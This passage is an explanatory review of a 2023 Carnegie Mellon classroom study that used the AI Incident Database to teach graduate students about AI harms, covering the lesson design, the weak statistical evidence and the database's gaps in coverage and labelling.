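# Testing the AI Incident Database as a Teaching Tool: The 2023 Classroom Study by Feffer, Martelaro and Heidari

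## What is the AI Incident Database, and how was it tested in a classroom?

The AI Incident Database (AIID) is a free website that collects reported cases in which an artificial intelligence system caused harm or nearly did. Its entries include crashes of self-driving cars, hiring software that marked women down, and faked videos of politicians. Anyone can search it or submit a case. Feffer, Martelaro and Heidari (2023), all at Carnegie Mellon University in the United States, tested it as teaching material in *The AI Incident Database as an Educational Tool to Raise Awareness*. They built one lesson around the database, gave it to one class, and compared the students' questionnaire answers from before and after the lesson.

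### An accident register for AI

The idea for the AI Incident Database comes from aviation. The US National Transportation Safety Board, the federal agency that investigates air crashes, keeps a searchable database of accidents and incidents, meaning events that made an accident much more likely. For example, a cockpit fire is an incident if the crew puts it out quickly, but an accident if it burns someone first. In the AI database's founding paper, *Preventing Repeated Real World AI Failures by Cataloging Incidents*, McGregor (2020) argued that commercial flying owes much of its safety to recording and studying failures, and noted that deaths per passenger mile had fallen 81-fold since 1970. People who built AI systems had no comparable database, only lists of failures that a few individuals kept on Google Docs and GitHub. A developer looking for failures relevant to a particular product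 had to page through the links.

McGregor's other model was the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures system, a public list of software security flaws that then held about 141,000 entries. Each flaw has a fixed number, so security researchers can be sure they are discussing the same one, and other groups can build severity scores and classifications on top of the list. The AIID uses the same kind of numbering for AI incidents.

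Air crash files contain flight data and the findings of expert investigators, whereas most of the AIID's material is journalism. Aviation also has a settled definition of an incident, while computer scientists and philosophers still disagree about what counts as AI. The AIID's editors therefore accept or reject cases under a set of rules that grows as new kinds of case arrive, as they explain on the database's criteria page.

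The AI Incident Database opened to the public in November 2020, according to its blog. It began as a project of the Partnership on AI, an organisation funded by technology companies and governed jointly by companies and civil society groups. The Responsible AI Collaborative, founded for the purpose, now runs the database.

The database contains two kinds of record, reports and incidents. A report is one article or document. An incident is one alleged event, which has its own number and can have many reports. For example, incident 3, the crashes of two Boeing 737 MAX airliners, already had 18 reports in 2020.

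Atherton and McGregor (2026), in *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database*, set out how an article turns into a numbered incident. Someone submits a link along with the title, author, dates and text, and the submission waits in a review queue until an editor picks it up. The editor then asks five things:

- Is there a specific event, as opposed to a trend or a general risk?
- Can one identify an AI system in it?
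- Did that system help to cause what happened? The working test is whether the harm would probably have come about in much the same way without it.
- Was there harm, or a near harm that something outside the system prevented?
- Does at least one source support the essentials?

If ordinary bad access control causes a company to leak staff data it gathered for an AI project, the case fails the third test. If a bank clerk stops a victim who is about to wire money to a caller with a cloned voice, the case passes the fourth test. A chatbot's wrong answer usually fails the fourth test if nobody relied on it.

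Next the editor searches for an existing record of the same event. If there is one, the editor adds the article to it as another report, and does the same with later lawsuits and official findings. If there is none, the editor opens a new incident, writes a cautious title and a summary of about 500 characters, and names the alleged developer of the system, whoever deployed it, and the people harmed. The guide says "alleged" because the editors do not try to settle whether each claim is true. This version of the guide dates from October 2026 and is more detailed than the rules in force when the students used the site, but the database has distinguished reports from incidents since it began.

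McGregor had four kinds of user in mind. A product manager planning a video recommender for children could find incident 1, in which YouTube Kids recommended inappropriate content, and write requirements to prevent a repeat. A risk officer at a social network about to launch automatic translation could search for "translate" and learn that police had arrested a user after "good morning" was mistranslated as "attack them". McGregor's example for engineers was a Chinese system that publicly shamed a woman for jaywalking when it had only detected her picture on the side of a bus. Researchers could cite incidents and count them. McGregor did not mention students, so the Carnegie Mellon lesson used the database in a way its founder had not described. McGregor (2026), in *Funding the AIID*, has since named educators among the groups that rely on the database, which had over 400,000 active users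 in 2025.

When Feffer and colleagues wrote their paper, the AI Incident Database held over 400 incidents and over 2,000 reports. It passed 500 incidents by May 2023, and *Editor's Story* (Atherton, Lam and colleagues, 2023) marked the milestone with profiles of the editors. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (2024) gives a total of over 750 incidents and 3,000 reports. By January 2026 there were more than 5,000 reports. In November 2026 the newest incident on the database's front page was number 1814, which makes the collection more than four times as large as the one the class explored. This comparison is rough because editors sometimes merge duplicates and retire a number.

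That growth doesn't measure how fast AI harm is increasing. Atherton (2026), in *AI Incident Roundup*, counted 148 new incidents for May to July 2026 and warned that clusters among them partly reflect what the editors chose to research. For instance, a group of cases from Kosovo came from a deliberate search through local news.

### Why past cases might help

Feffer and colleagues begin by observing that AI failures repeat. In 2015 a Google system tagged Black people as gorillas, and in 2021 a Meta system labelled videos of Black men as primates. They give three more such pairs, including two chatbots that produced hateful or offensive language, one from Microsoft in 2016 and one from the South Korean startup Scatter Lab in 2020. They believe one major reason failures repeat is that the people who build AI systems do not know about earlier harms and so cannot picture similar ones in their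 own products.

A developer who has never seen a certain kind of harm finds it hard to foresee. In 2020, Boyarskaya, Olteanu and Crawford described this problem in AI development as a "failure of imagination", a phrase from the science fiction writer Arthur C. Clarke. A 2019 survey of machine learning practitioners by Holstein and colleagues offers some support for the idea. The survey was about fairness problems, and over half of the respondents said they had discovered serious issues only after deploying a system.

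Similar failures may have causes other than ignorance of earlier ones. The pairs show that such failures recur, but not whether the second team had heard of the first case. Engineers at Meta could have known about the Google case and still lacked the time, test data or incentive to prevent their own. If that is usually what happens, teaching people about past incidents will help less than the authors hope. They present the premise as a belief, and the study does not test it.

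Companies and researchers had already produced other tools for anticipating harm, including checklists, engineering guidelines, and card games in which a team speculates about what its product might do to people. Martelaro had co-written a paper on one such exercise, about self-driving cars. Feffer, Martelaro and Heidari do not dismiss these tools, but they suspect that the tools work best for people who already know a good deal. Given a prompt such as "could this system discriminate?", someone who has never read about a discriminatory system may not think of any concrete possibilities. On this view, people need to learn about real cases first, and the best time to do so is before they begin a career in AI.

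In 2020, Fiesler, Garrett and Beard analysed syllabuses from university technology ethics courses and found that the learning goals focused far more on conceptual skills than on specific knowledge. Engineering schools, by contrast, have long taught from disasters such as the Challenger explosion and the Exxon Valdez oil spill. Many AI ethics classes did assign news stories about AI failures. But there was little evidence on how well teaching from cases works, even in engineering ethics. Feffer and colleagues knew of no earlier attempt to evaluate a tool for teaching awareness of AI harms, nor of any study of the AIID in a classroom.

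### The lesson, step by step

Before the class, students filled in a questionnaire that took 10 to 15 minutes. It covered their education, their reasons for taking the course, one use of machine learning that excited them and one that worried them, and where they had learned of each. It also asked how they followed AI news. The question that later carried most weight asked which of seven values was the most urgent to address if society is to use machine learning responsibly where the stakes are high. Students could pick only one, or write in another. The descriptions came from a 2022 survey by Jakesch and colleagues; in shortened form they were:

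| Value | What it asks of an AI system or its developers |
|---|---|
| Fairness | Treats people equally, works equally well for everyone, does not reinforce stereotypes |
| Safety | Performs reliably and safely; developers anticipate physical, emotional and psychological harm |
| Transparency | Produces decisions that people can understand |
| Privacy | Collects little sensitive data, gives notice and asks for consent |
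| Accountability and governance | Makes clear who is responsible and liable, and offers a way to appeal |
| Autonomy | Leaves people choices and control over their lives |
| Performance | Gives useful, accurate results with little delay |

The options overlap. Safety in particular can cover a car that hits a pedestrian, a chatbot that distresses a user, and almost any system that is simply unreliable.

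The class was the first lecture of the course and lasted 80 minutes. The instructor explained why a shared record of incidents is useful and showed students the site's table view, which lists ten incidents per page. Each student then received a number from 1 to 40 and went to that page, so the class as a whole skimmed most of the database instead of only the latest entries. From the ten summaries on the page, each student chose the incident that most caught their attention, because it was new to them, was surprising, or might have large effects, and read it closely. The incidents students studied in depth were therefore more striking than a fair sample would have been.

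The students answered six questions about the chosen incident, each in a word or two: who published the story, what domain the incident occurred in, what the concern was, who was at least partly responsible, who was or could have been harmed, and how the incident was finally addressed.

Student 4 chose a case about Amazon, almost certainly incident 37. According to the AI Incident Database's *Enterprise AI systems* page, Amazon reportedly developed a tool between 2014 and 2017 to score job applicants and trained it on a decade of résumés, largely from men. The student had plenty of choice on the first question, since Reuters covered the story in 2018 and the database now has 34 reports under that number. The student gave the domain as "Ecommerce" and the nature of the incident as "sexual bias", and named Amazon as the responsible party and "Female applicants" as the people harmed. For the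 outcome, the student wrote "Fired the AI algorithm", as Amazon had scrapped the tool. The exercise took the student from a headline to a cause, a victim and an outcome in a few minutes. It did not demand much precision, since the student could answer "Ecommerce", which is Amazon's business, when the harm was in hiring.

Other students had picked conflicts between Wikipedia bots, a British algorithm for sorting visa applications, and a deepfake of Ukraine's president. Few of them found that their incident had been resolved as clearly as Amazon's. Seven students answered "unclear" to the last question, and another seven wrote "no", "not" or "none".

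Students then formed small groups with nearby classmates and looked for an incident from 2019 or later that the database did not yet contain. Groups that got stuck could browse other views of the data, or the review queue, for ideas. After 15 minutes without success, they could stop and describe their search instead. Groups that found an incident submitted a report to the real database and uploaded a screenshot to the course website. Students also experienced some of the site's weak points, such as the wait for review.

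The instructor closed with a discussion of those weak points. It covered which news sources the database tended to miss, whether it was up to date, and what anyone could do about it if it wasn't.

Within three days, the students completed a second questionnaire, which took about seven minutes. They answered the question about the seven values again, and more of them now chose safety or accountability. They also reported whether exploring the database had changed their motivation, their worries about particular uses of AI, or their view of what machine learning experts can do, and how easy they had found the site to use. Neither questionnaire tested students' imagination directly by having them describe what might go wrong with an unfamiliar system.

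Everything the students reported afterwards was a response to the combination of browsing, group work and discussion. Feffer, Martelaro and Heidari state that they evaluated one activity using the AIID, not the database itself, and that a different activity might have produced different results.

### The students and their consent

The university's computer science unit offered the course as a graduate-level elective on the social and ethical implications of AI. Thirty-six students answered at least one of the questionnaires and 30 answered both, so every before-and-after comparison uses only those 30. Men and women were evenly represented. Most students came from science, technology, engineering or mathematics, most described their politics as liberal, and none was over 40. Enrolment required a previous course in machine learning, but 73% of the students had no training in ethics, and some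 of the rest had only briefly covered topics like fairness in a technical course.

The students were close to the audience Feffer, Martelaro and Heidari wanted to reach, future developers with technical skill and little exposure to AI's harms. But they had chosen an ethics course that no degree required, so a lesson that works for them might not work for students who have to be there.

Everyone enrolled had to do the exercise because it counted towards participation and homework, but their answers could be used for research unless they opted out. To opt out, a student signed a form and sent it to another student who was not on the teaching staff, and who kept the names from the instructor until after final grades. Nobody was paid, and opting out did not affect marks. A script replaced email addresses with random numbers before the researchers who taught the course saw any data. The university's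 ethics board approved the arrangement.

No one opted out. Two of the three authors were teaching the course, and they concede that students may have felt obliged to support their instructors' research despite these precautions, and that this may have affected what they wrote.

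## Did the lesson change what students thought, and how strong is the evidence?

After the lesson, 66.7% of the students said that exploring the AI Incident Database had made them more motivated to take the course, and the rest said their motivation had not changed. Students also named new worries about AI, and most expected to use the database again. But Feffer and colleagues asked only one question, about the most urgent value, in the same form before and after the lesson. Twelve of the 30 students changed their answer, and a shift like theirs could easily arise by chance.

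### What the students reported

Students' answers before the lesson offer some support for this kind of teaching. Twenty-three students had learned about the AI use that excited them from educational material, such as courses or research projects. For the use that worried them, students mentioned social media and personal encounters 26 times, and sources that might count as educational only 12 times. The exciting uses included drug discovery and climate modelling, and the worrying ones included deepfakes, autonomous weapons and facial recognition in public places. Feffer and colleagues conclude that teachers should take care to present the technology realistically. Each student named only one use of each kind, so the counts are a rough guide to what their courses had covered.

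After the lesson, at least six students reported a new concern about generative models and at least four about facial recognition. Self-driving cars and medicine came up three times each. One student already disliked facial recognition but learned that entertainment venues used it from two incidents in the database, about lawyers barred from Radio City Music Hall and Madison Square Garden. Another felt uneasy about Vall-E, a Microsoft program that imitates voices, after hearing of it in the group exercise. The totals don't separate concerns that came from the database from those that came from the group work. Students had also listed generative models among their worries before the lesson, so some of these concerns were new to the student but not to the class.

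Most students said they would return to the database either frequently (at least every week or two) or occasionally (every few months). That would be a change, since most got their AI news from both social and traditional media, more commonly social media. But it is easy for a student to tell an instructor, a few days after class, that the website the instructor chose looks useful. The researchers did not follow up on whether anyone went back.

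The lesson helped students least in working out what an engineer should do. Most still believed that machine learning experts have a crucial role in preventing harm, but exploring the database had not given them a better idea of how to prevent it. One wrote that developers should keep the social and political effects of their models in mind, but was unsure how they could do so technically. Several now thought more about accountability. One was struck by "how few incidents had been truly resolved", and another wanted regulators to offer incentives and carry out periodic audits.

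One student's comment conflicts with the idea behind the lesson, that failures repeat largely because developers don't know about earlier ones. After reading about people at risk of physical harm, the student thought that many of the engineers had known the risks and done nothing until the media raised them. If the student was right, those engineers needed a reason to act on harm they had already foreseen.

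### The question asked twice

The 30 students who completed both questionnaires answered the value question as follows:

| Most urgent value | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | 9 | 12 | +3 |
| Accountability and governance | 3 | 6 | +3 |
| Fairness | 9 | 6 | −3 |
| Transparency | 6 | 3 | −3 |
| Privacy | 3 | 2 | −1 |
| Performance | 0 | 1 | +1 |
| Autonomy | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Eighteen students gave the same answer both times. Of the 12 who changed, eight switched to safety or accountability from another value, and two switched from one of those two to another value. The most common change, made by three students, was from fairness to safety.

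Feffer and colleagues welcome the direction of the shift. They cite a survey by Jakesch and colleagues, which found that AI practitioners put fairness above safety while the American public does the reverse. They think future developers whose priorities are closer to the public's may increase demand for the kind of rules that made other industries safer.

This is different from becoming more aware of harm, though. Students could choose only one value, so more could choose safety only if fewer chose something else. A student who became more worried about all seven values would have given the same answer as before. One who switched from fairness to safety may have learned nothing about either.

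### Could the shift be chance?

Feffer, Martelaro and Heidari ran two statistical tests on these answers. Both extend McNemar's test, which researchers use when the same people choose between two options on two occasions. McNemar's test leaves out everyone who gave the same answer twice and compares the number who switched in each direction. If people are no more likely to switch one way than the other, the two numbers should be about equal.

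The Stuart-Maxwell test serves the same purpose when there are more than two options. Its null hypothesis is that the two sets of totals have the same distribution, according to *Table2x2.homogeneity*, a manual page for the statistics package statsmodels. The test weighs the change in each value's total, here −3 for fairness, +3 for safety and so on, against the amount of switching. Five students left fairness and two joined it, so seven moves produced a net change of three, which is not a very lopsided result. The statistic is dᵀS⁻¹d, where d is the list of changes and S is a matrix. The diagonal of S holds the number of moves into or out of each value, and the other entries are minus the number of moves between each pair of values. The changes must add up to zero, so one value has to be left out as redundant. Nobody chose autonomy, which leaves six values and therefore five degrees of freedom,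 as Signorell explains in *Stuart-Maxwell Marginal Homogeneity Test*, in the manual for the software the authors used.

The paper gives only the p-values, but the test statistics can be calculated from its table of answers. The Stuart-Maxwell statistic is about 5.67, which matches the published p-value of 0.34. It would have to be at least 11.07 to meet the usual threshold for significance. The Bhapkar test uses the same changes but a smaller estimate of how much they vary by chance. Its statistic is about 6.99, with a published p-value of 0.22. Signorell, in *Bhapkar Marginal Homogeneity Test*, recommends it as the more powerful of the two tests and notes that they agree when the sample is large. Here the two statistics differ by more than a fifth, which suggests that 30 students is not a large sample for this purpose.

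Feffer, Martelaro and Heidari report that neither result is significant, but they call the p-values "somewhat close" to 0.05, given only 30 pairs, and treat this as a reason for more research. The p-values are not close to 0.05. With a p-value of 0.34, about one class in three would show changes at least this large even if there were no underlying shift. For the more favourable test, the figure is still above one in five.

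Even the most promising comparison gives only weak evidence that the lesson changed students' views. Suppose we combine safety and accountability into one option after seeing that both went up. Eight students moved into that option and two moved out. If each of those ten moves were a coin toss, a split at least that uneven would still occur about 11% of the time.

They are right that 30 pairs give a test like this little power, meaning little chance of detecting a real shift. They cite earlier work which found that such tests need hundreds of pairs. The Stuart-Maxwell statistic grows in proportion to class size, so if 60 students had moved in the same proportions, it would have been about 11.3, just over the threshold. But a second group of 30 might have moved differently or not at all. The study therefore can't show whether the lesson changed students' priorities.

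The paper's wording varies on whether the lesson changed what students thought. According to the abstract, the database "instills in them a sense of urgency" about safety and accountability. The results section describes a shift that the activity "appears to have caused", but also warns against causal claims. The conclusion's wording, "may have shifted", fits the numbers better.

### Who moved, and why

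After the lesson, five of the ten students with earlier training in AI ethics chose accountability, compared with one of the 20 without. The authors don't report what each group had answered beforehand, so this gap alone doesn't show that the groups responded differently to the lesson. But in the full table, only two of the six students who chose accountability afterward had also chosen it before, so at least three of the trained students must have switched to it.

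That difference is striking for such a small class. If you drew six students at random from the 30, five or more would come from the trained group less than 1% of the time. But the authors noticed the pattern after collecting the data. The first questionnaire recorded about ten facts about each student, from degree subject to gender, and each fact could be compared with six values. With that many possible comparisons, finding one that looks this unlikely would not be surprising.

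They report a second split, by politics. All six students who chose accountability were among the 22 out of 30 who leaned left. The evidence for this split is weaker, since six students drawn at random would all lean left about one time in eight.

If the difference by training is real, it is awkward for the authors, who had offered the database as a way to give beginners the knowledge that other tools assume. The students who drew the lesson about accountability would be the ones who already had some background. Testing this would require a study that planned the comparison in advance and had enough trained and untrained students.

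Feffer and colleagues suggest that the overall shift was a response to what students read. They classified 16 of the 31 incidents that students chose to study as safety cases, eight as fairness, five as autonomy, and one each as privacy and transparency. They counted none as accountability cases, because calls for oversight follow a harm rather than cause it. They think students turned to accountability because most incidents had no serious consequences for those responsible. Of the 32 students, 14 gave the outcome as "unclear", "no" or similar. Several others described a fix, such as a deleted video or a withdrawn algorithm, but none mentioned a fine or any other penalty for a developer.

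This explanation is plausible, and the comment about how few incidents had been resolved fits it well. Other details fit less well. Five students studied cases about autonomy, yet nobody named autonomy as the most urgent value. The authors also mention data misuse as a kind of incident that may have driven the shift, but one fewer student chose privacy after the lesson. Students also picked their own incidents, so those who already cared most about safety may have been more likely to choose a car crash. A first check would be whether the students who read about safety failures were the ones who moved to safety, but the authors don't report this. They leave their explanation for later work to verify.

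### What else could explain the answers

The study had a before-and-after design with no comparison group. Between the two questionnaires, the students also listened to their instructor, talked with classmates and may have read several days of AI news, any of which could have changed their answers. Some answers would probably have changed anyway, because the options overlap and people don't always make the same hard choice twice. The study would have needed students who filled in both questionnaires without the lesson to estimate how many of the 12 switches would have happened anyway.

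The discussion is a particular problem because students spent part of it proposing ways to hold developers accountable, including human checks on automated decisions and "datasheets" that document where a dataset came from. The authors call it a follow-up discussion but do not make clear whether this part came before or after the second questionnaire. If it came before, it may have done as much as the database to make accountability seem urgent. The authors acknowledge that social interaction may have influenced the answers and suggest that later studies have students explore the database alone.

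The written comments also need some caution, partly because students may have wanted to please their instructors. The researchers say they selected comments relevant to their research questions and left out many generic ones. Some students are also quoted more than once, including one who supplied the remarks about the surprising number of incidents, about Vall-E, and about engineers who knew the risks. The comments show what some students took from the lesson, but they are a poor guide to how many felt the same.

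Students answered two questionnaires, with no later follow-up. Neither questionnaire tested what students knew about past incidents or how well they could foresee new harms, so the "awareness" in the paper's title is the students' own account of their awareness soon after the class.

### How it compares with other studies

Most research on teaching AI ethics has similar weaknesses. In *AI ethics education* (2026), Hillis, Bhattacharjee and colleagues reviewed 43 works on university teaching published up to 2024. Most were conceptual or descriptive. Fifteen used surveys, six used assignments or exams, and three used interviews with students. Twenty-eight works reported greater ethical awareness, the most common outcome, but many papers stated what students would learn without testing whether they had. The reviewers found no study that followed students over time. Because few works reported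 neutral or negative results, they suspected that researchers publish mainly their successes.

By that standard, Feffer, Martelaro and Heidari did fairly well. They asked one question twice, published the full table of answers, and reported two unfavourable test results. Their lesson also drew attention to subjects that courses tend to neglect. Hillis and colleagues found bias and fairness in 27 of the 43 works, but accountability and "security and safety" in only nine each.

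Some newer studies offer no better evidence. *A Human-Centered Approach to Ethical AI Education in Underresourced Secondary Schools* (2026) relies mainly on a survey at the end of a course, with no earlier answers to compare. *Ethics Training Agents* (2026) describes groups of three students discussing ethical issues with three AI agents, without a comparison group or a later follow-up. Its authors explain that a fair comparison is hard to design because removing the agents would also make the group smaller, and replacing them with people would change several things at once.

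A stronger design is possible in an ordinary course, however. *Bridging GenAI policy and practice* (2026) examined whether brief teaching could get programming students to use AI chatbots in ways that help them learn. Students in a compulsory introductory course took a test in the first week and were randomly assigned to one of four versions of a lesson in the eighth. They were tested again straight after the lesson and about six weeks later, in a supervised final exam with no access to AI. The subject was different, but random assignment and a delayed test would answer many of the doubts about the database lesson.

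Later papers cite the 2023 study with varying care. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* cites it when describing the database as a public educational resource. Russo, Orlando and colleagues (2025), in *Automating AI Failure Tracking*, say that it evaluated how effective the database is for building awareness, but don't give the result. Richards, Benn and Zilka (2025), in *From Incidents to Insights*, write that the database "positively influenced" students' understanding and sense of urgency in an undergraduate machine learning course. The course was actually a graduate-level ethics elective. The students reported the positive influence themselves, and the shift in their values was not statistically significant.

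## What limits of the database did the class and later research find?

Most students found the AI Incident Database easy or very easy to use, but about a third rated it neutral, hard or very hard. Students wanted faster review of submissions and wider promotion of the site. Researchers have since described three more serious limits that the 2023 class study did not establish. These concern which harms reach the database, how editors label them, and which points of view the records leave out.

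### What the class ran into

In the second questionnaire, students rated the site's interface on a five-point scale. The class had only about thirty students, and the ratings don't show what gave them trouble. They also had more help than most visitors, since the instructor had shown them the table view and told each of them which page to open. In written comments, students asked for more publicity so that more people would use the site and contribute to it.

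Nearly two weeks after the class, Feffer and colleagues downloaded the review queue and sorted the submissions by age. The queue held both full reports and "quick adds", which are only links to news stories. Most full reports had waited one to two weeks, and the class's own were still among them. The links were generally older. Many had waited one to two years, though almost as many had arrived within the past month.

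The class may have shaped the first of these results. Its groups had all submitted their reports at about the same time, nearly two weeks earlier, and most reports in the queue were about that old. If few other people were submitting full reports, the result partly reflected the students' own submissions.

A snapshot of a queue can also overstate the usual wait, because difficult submissions stay in the queue while easy ones leave. If ten reports arrive every week, and the editors deal with nine of them in a day but take a year over the tenth, then after a year the queue will contain about 52 slow reports and one or two fast ones. The average report in the queue will have been there for about six months, even though most reports get through in a day. A snapshot can understate the wait too, since a report that has waited two weeks so far may have months to go. The authors acknowledge that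 their method may overestimate the delay, and explain that they found no way to match submission dates with approval dates.

The check shows that some links had been awaiting review for more than a year and that the class's reports were still awaiting review after nearly two weeks, but it doesn't show how long a typical report takes. Because review is slow, students may not find the newest failures in the database. A case that a group submits may also not appear on the site until after the next few classes.

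To see where the database's information comes from, Feffer and colleagues then collected the links in the reports for about 450 incidents, almost all the incidents in the database at the time, and reduced each link to the name of its site. The most common sources were general news organisations such as the *New York Times* and the BBC, and technology publications such as *Wired* and *Ars Technica*. Independent journalism, Medium posts and tweets also appeared. The researchers suggest that this breadth may be why students found the material useful and sometimes surprising. They present the result as a word cloud, which shows more frequent names in larger type but doesn't give each source's share of the links. A wide range of outlets can still cover a narrow range of harms, especially if they publish in the same language and follow the same companies.

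### Which harms reach the database

Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, describe six filters that a harm must pass before it appears in a public incident database. McGregor, who founded the AIID, is one of the co-authors. One of their examples is a credit-scoring model, in a country where people don't speak English, that marks down everyone who lives in certain postcodes. The filters would apply to it as follows:

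1. **Detection.** Someone has to notice the harm. An applicant who receives one refusal can't see a pattern across postcodes.
2. **Attribution.** Someone has to recognise that an AI system was at fault, and not the applicant's finances or a bank clerk.
3. **Recording.** Someone has to write down what happened, and the record has to survive.
4. **Disclosure and reporting.** The record has to reach a person who will report it. In the example, no applicant can afford to bring a claim and no journalist covers the story.
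5. **Capture.** The database has to pick up the report, which for the AIID usually means that a contributor reads an article and submits it.
6. **Scope.** The case has to fit the database's definition of an incident.

The lender in the example eventually replaces the model, and nobody identifies the problem. By contrast, a fatal self-driving car crash that a regulator investigates will easily pass most of the filters.

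Small differences at each filter produce a large difference at the end because the chances multiply. Nobody knows the real chances, but as an illustration, if a harm had a 50% chance of passing each of the six filters, only one in 64 such harms would reach the database. With a 95% chance at each filter, about three in four would.

Mengesha and colleagues estimated the gap for one kind of harm: conversations in which a chatbot encouraged a US user's thoughts of suicide or self-harm, or failed to discourage them. They found two matching incidents in the AIID for 2024 and 12 for 2025. From OpenAI's published figures and data on chatbot use, they estimated that there were about 2.4 million such conversations in 2024 and 4 million in 2025. The estimate assumes that other companies' chatbots and users behave like OpenAI's. It also takes the rate of bad answers from OpenAI's tests on especially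 challenging conversations, so the totals may well be too high. Even if they were a hundred times too high, there would still be far more conversations than recorded incidents. However, a few of the 12 incidents cover many conversations each, including one based on OpenAI's statement about how many users showed signs of suicidal thinking.

The same example shows why a student shouldn't read a trend from the number of incidents. That number rose from two to 12, but by the researchers' estimate, the number of conversations in which people sought this kind of support also tripled, from 4 million to 12 million. The share that went badly fell from about 60% to about a third, although more people came to harm in total.

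The filters also favour certain kinds of story. Richards and colleagues analysed the 962 incidents and 4,743 reports in the database in March 2025. They argue that news organisations tend to cover surprising or controversial AI failures, and that contributors submit only a small fraction of this coverage, almost all of it in English. Harms that nobody has yet investigated or described clearly are likely to be missing.

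The recorded incidents are concentrated among a few companies and a few kinds of event. Large technology companies had developed or deployed the system in 35% of the incidents. Richards and colleagues found 41 incidents about Tesla crashes and 44 about scams, almost all of which used deepfakes. Seven incidents concerned ShotSpotter, a product that police use to locate gunfire from sound. The researchers suspect that police cases may be prominent partly because a small team of editors submitted many of the reports. The concentration was stronger in the 2023 class, where 17 of the 32 students who named a responsible party for their incident named a company on Richards and colleagues' list of large technology firms. Students chose the incident that most caught their attention, so their preference for famous names probably added to the database's existing skew.

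A small group of people supplies most of the database's material. By mid-2026, according to Mengesha and colleagues, 123 named contributors had provided 4,932 of its 5,866 submissions. One prolific contributor told Richards and colleagues that they stop looking for more articles about an incident when new ones add nothing or when they run out of time. An incident with 30 reports is therefore not necessarily more important, or more widely covered in the press, than an incident with one. The wider promotion that some students asked for could improve the database's coverage, since more contributors could bring in cases that the present ones never come across.

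Later research suggests that automated collection finds many incidents that human selection misses. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) combined three public databases and removed duplicates. Two of them, the AIID and the similar AIAAIC Repository, rely on people to select cases. The third belongs to the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation, and uses language models to sort news stories. Of the 9,001 incidents since 2016, 6,129 came only from the OECD's monitor. That number may be too high, because the researchers set their software to keep two records separate when it was unclear whether they described the same event. All three sources depend on the press, and Allmendinger and colleagues warn that such databases miss unreported incidents and over-represent large English-speaking companies. Using another database would therefore give a student more cases,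 but with many of the same gaps and biases.

The database also has little information about what happened after incidents. Since 2023, the AIID's editors have marked reports that contain a response from the company or person responsible. Richards and colleagues found such marks on only 48 of the 962 incidents. They judged that five of the 163 marked reports were official, proactive responses, and that most of the others recorded the reactions of victims, parents, legislators and others. These gaps make it hard to check the 2023 class's impression that few incidents had been resolved. Some companies surely did escape consequences, but when a record gives no outcome, a student can't tell whether nothing happened or nobody submitted the later article.

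### Cases that are hard to date, count and label

Agarwal and Nene (2025), in *Standardised schema and taxonomy for AI incident databases in critical digital infrastructure*, note that an incident's basic record has no fields for location, sector, severity, cause or type of harm. Their comparison is somewhat harsh. It marks the database as having no links to news articles, although every incident has them through its reports, and it leaves out the taxonomies, which are extra sets of labels that supply some of the missing detail.

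The two main taxonomies answer different questions. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University, designed one to describe harm. The other, called Goals, Methods, and Failures (GMF), describes the technical reasons for a failure. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database*, which several of the database's editors wrote, gives the number of incidents with each set of labels in 2024, when the database held over 750:

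| Taxonomy | What the labels describe | Incidents labelled in 2024 | A difficulty the editors report |
|---|---|---|---|
| CSET AI Harm | Whether harm was tangible, such as injury or financial loss, or intangible; whether it happened or only might | 214 | People who label the same incident can disagree, especially about intangible harm |
| GMF | What the system was for, what techniques it used, what technical fault led to harm | 188 | Some harms, such as malicious deepfakes, involve no technical fault |

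Fewer than three in ten incidents had CSET labels, and about a quarter had GMF labels. A student who searched by either set of labels in 2024 would have missed most of the collection, and would have had no reason to think the labelled incidents were typical. The database had grown to 1,460 incidents by mid-2026, so editors would have needed to label roughly 200 more under each scheme to keep the same shares. Allmendinger and colleagues note that researchers have also applied a third scheme, the risk types of MIT's AI Risk Repository, to the AIID's incidents.

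More labelling would not solve every problem, because some events don't fit the form of an incident. The editors' main example is the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, which is incident 101. Dutch authorities wrongly accused families of tax fraud, partly because of a discriminatory algorithm. The accusations left families with severe financial burdens, many children went into foster care, and the scandal eventually brought down the government. To enter this in a database, an editor has to make several choices:

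- **When did it happen?** It is unclear when the faulty parts of the algorithm came into use, so there is no clear start. There is no clear end either, since a child who has grown up in foster care is still living with the consequences. The editors' own citation gives a single year, 2018.
- **How many incidents was it?** The database has one entry for the whole scandal. In a simple count, it therefore weighs as much as one offensive answer from a chatbot. If each family had its own entry, the scandal would be easier to see but could swamp everything else.
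- **What kind of harm was it?** The families' financial losses are tangible under the CSET scheme. Discrimination and damage to family life are harder to observe, and two careful people might label them differently.
- **What went wrong technically?** A system that operates over a long period may change several times, so there may be several faults to find, and the algorithm was only part of the reason for the accusations.

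The scandal appears in the database as a single event in 2018, so students who only sorted incidents by year or counted them would not see how serious it was. They would have to read the reports to learn that it was among the most serious cases in the database.

Repeated harms create a similar difficulty. The database has separate entries for a Tesla that allegedly braked suddenly in a tunnel and for Teslas that mistook the moon for a yellow traffic light. But it covers more than a dozen fatal accidents in a single entry, incident 711, on the US government investigation that followed them, because the reports didn't contain enough detail to separate them. The problem is worse for chatbots with millions of users, since even a rare mistake can affect thousands of people in nearly the same way. The editors have proposed recording a repeat as a "variant" of an incident when the same system causes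 similar harm for the same reasons. Until a database does this consistently, students can't use it to learn how common a failure is, only that it is possible.

Some harms are spread across so many people that no single victim stands out. In incident 348, YouTube allegedly recommended videos about election fraud most often to people who already doubted the result. It is hard to say that any one viewer was harmed, but the effect on public debate could be serious. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* explains that the AIID accepts such cases but describes them as perhaps the hardest to analyse and compare. A student looking for a vivid example is more likely to choose a car crash, which has a date, a place and a victim.

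### What the records leave out about disagreement

A well-documented harm may still teach a student little about the decision behind it. In their 2025 review, *Learning about AI ethics from cases*, Knight, McGrath and colleagues examined 14 collections of AI cases, including the AIID, mostly as they stood in early 2023. They checked whether each collection's fields and categories showed the ethical principles involved, the different views people held, and the connections between cases.

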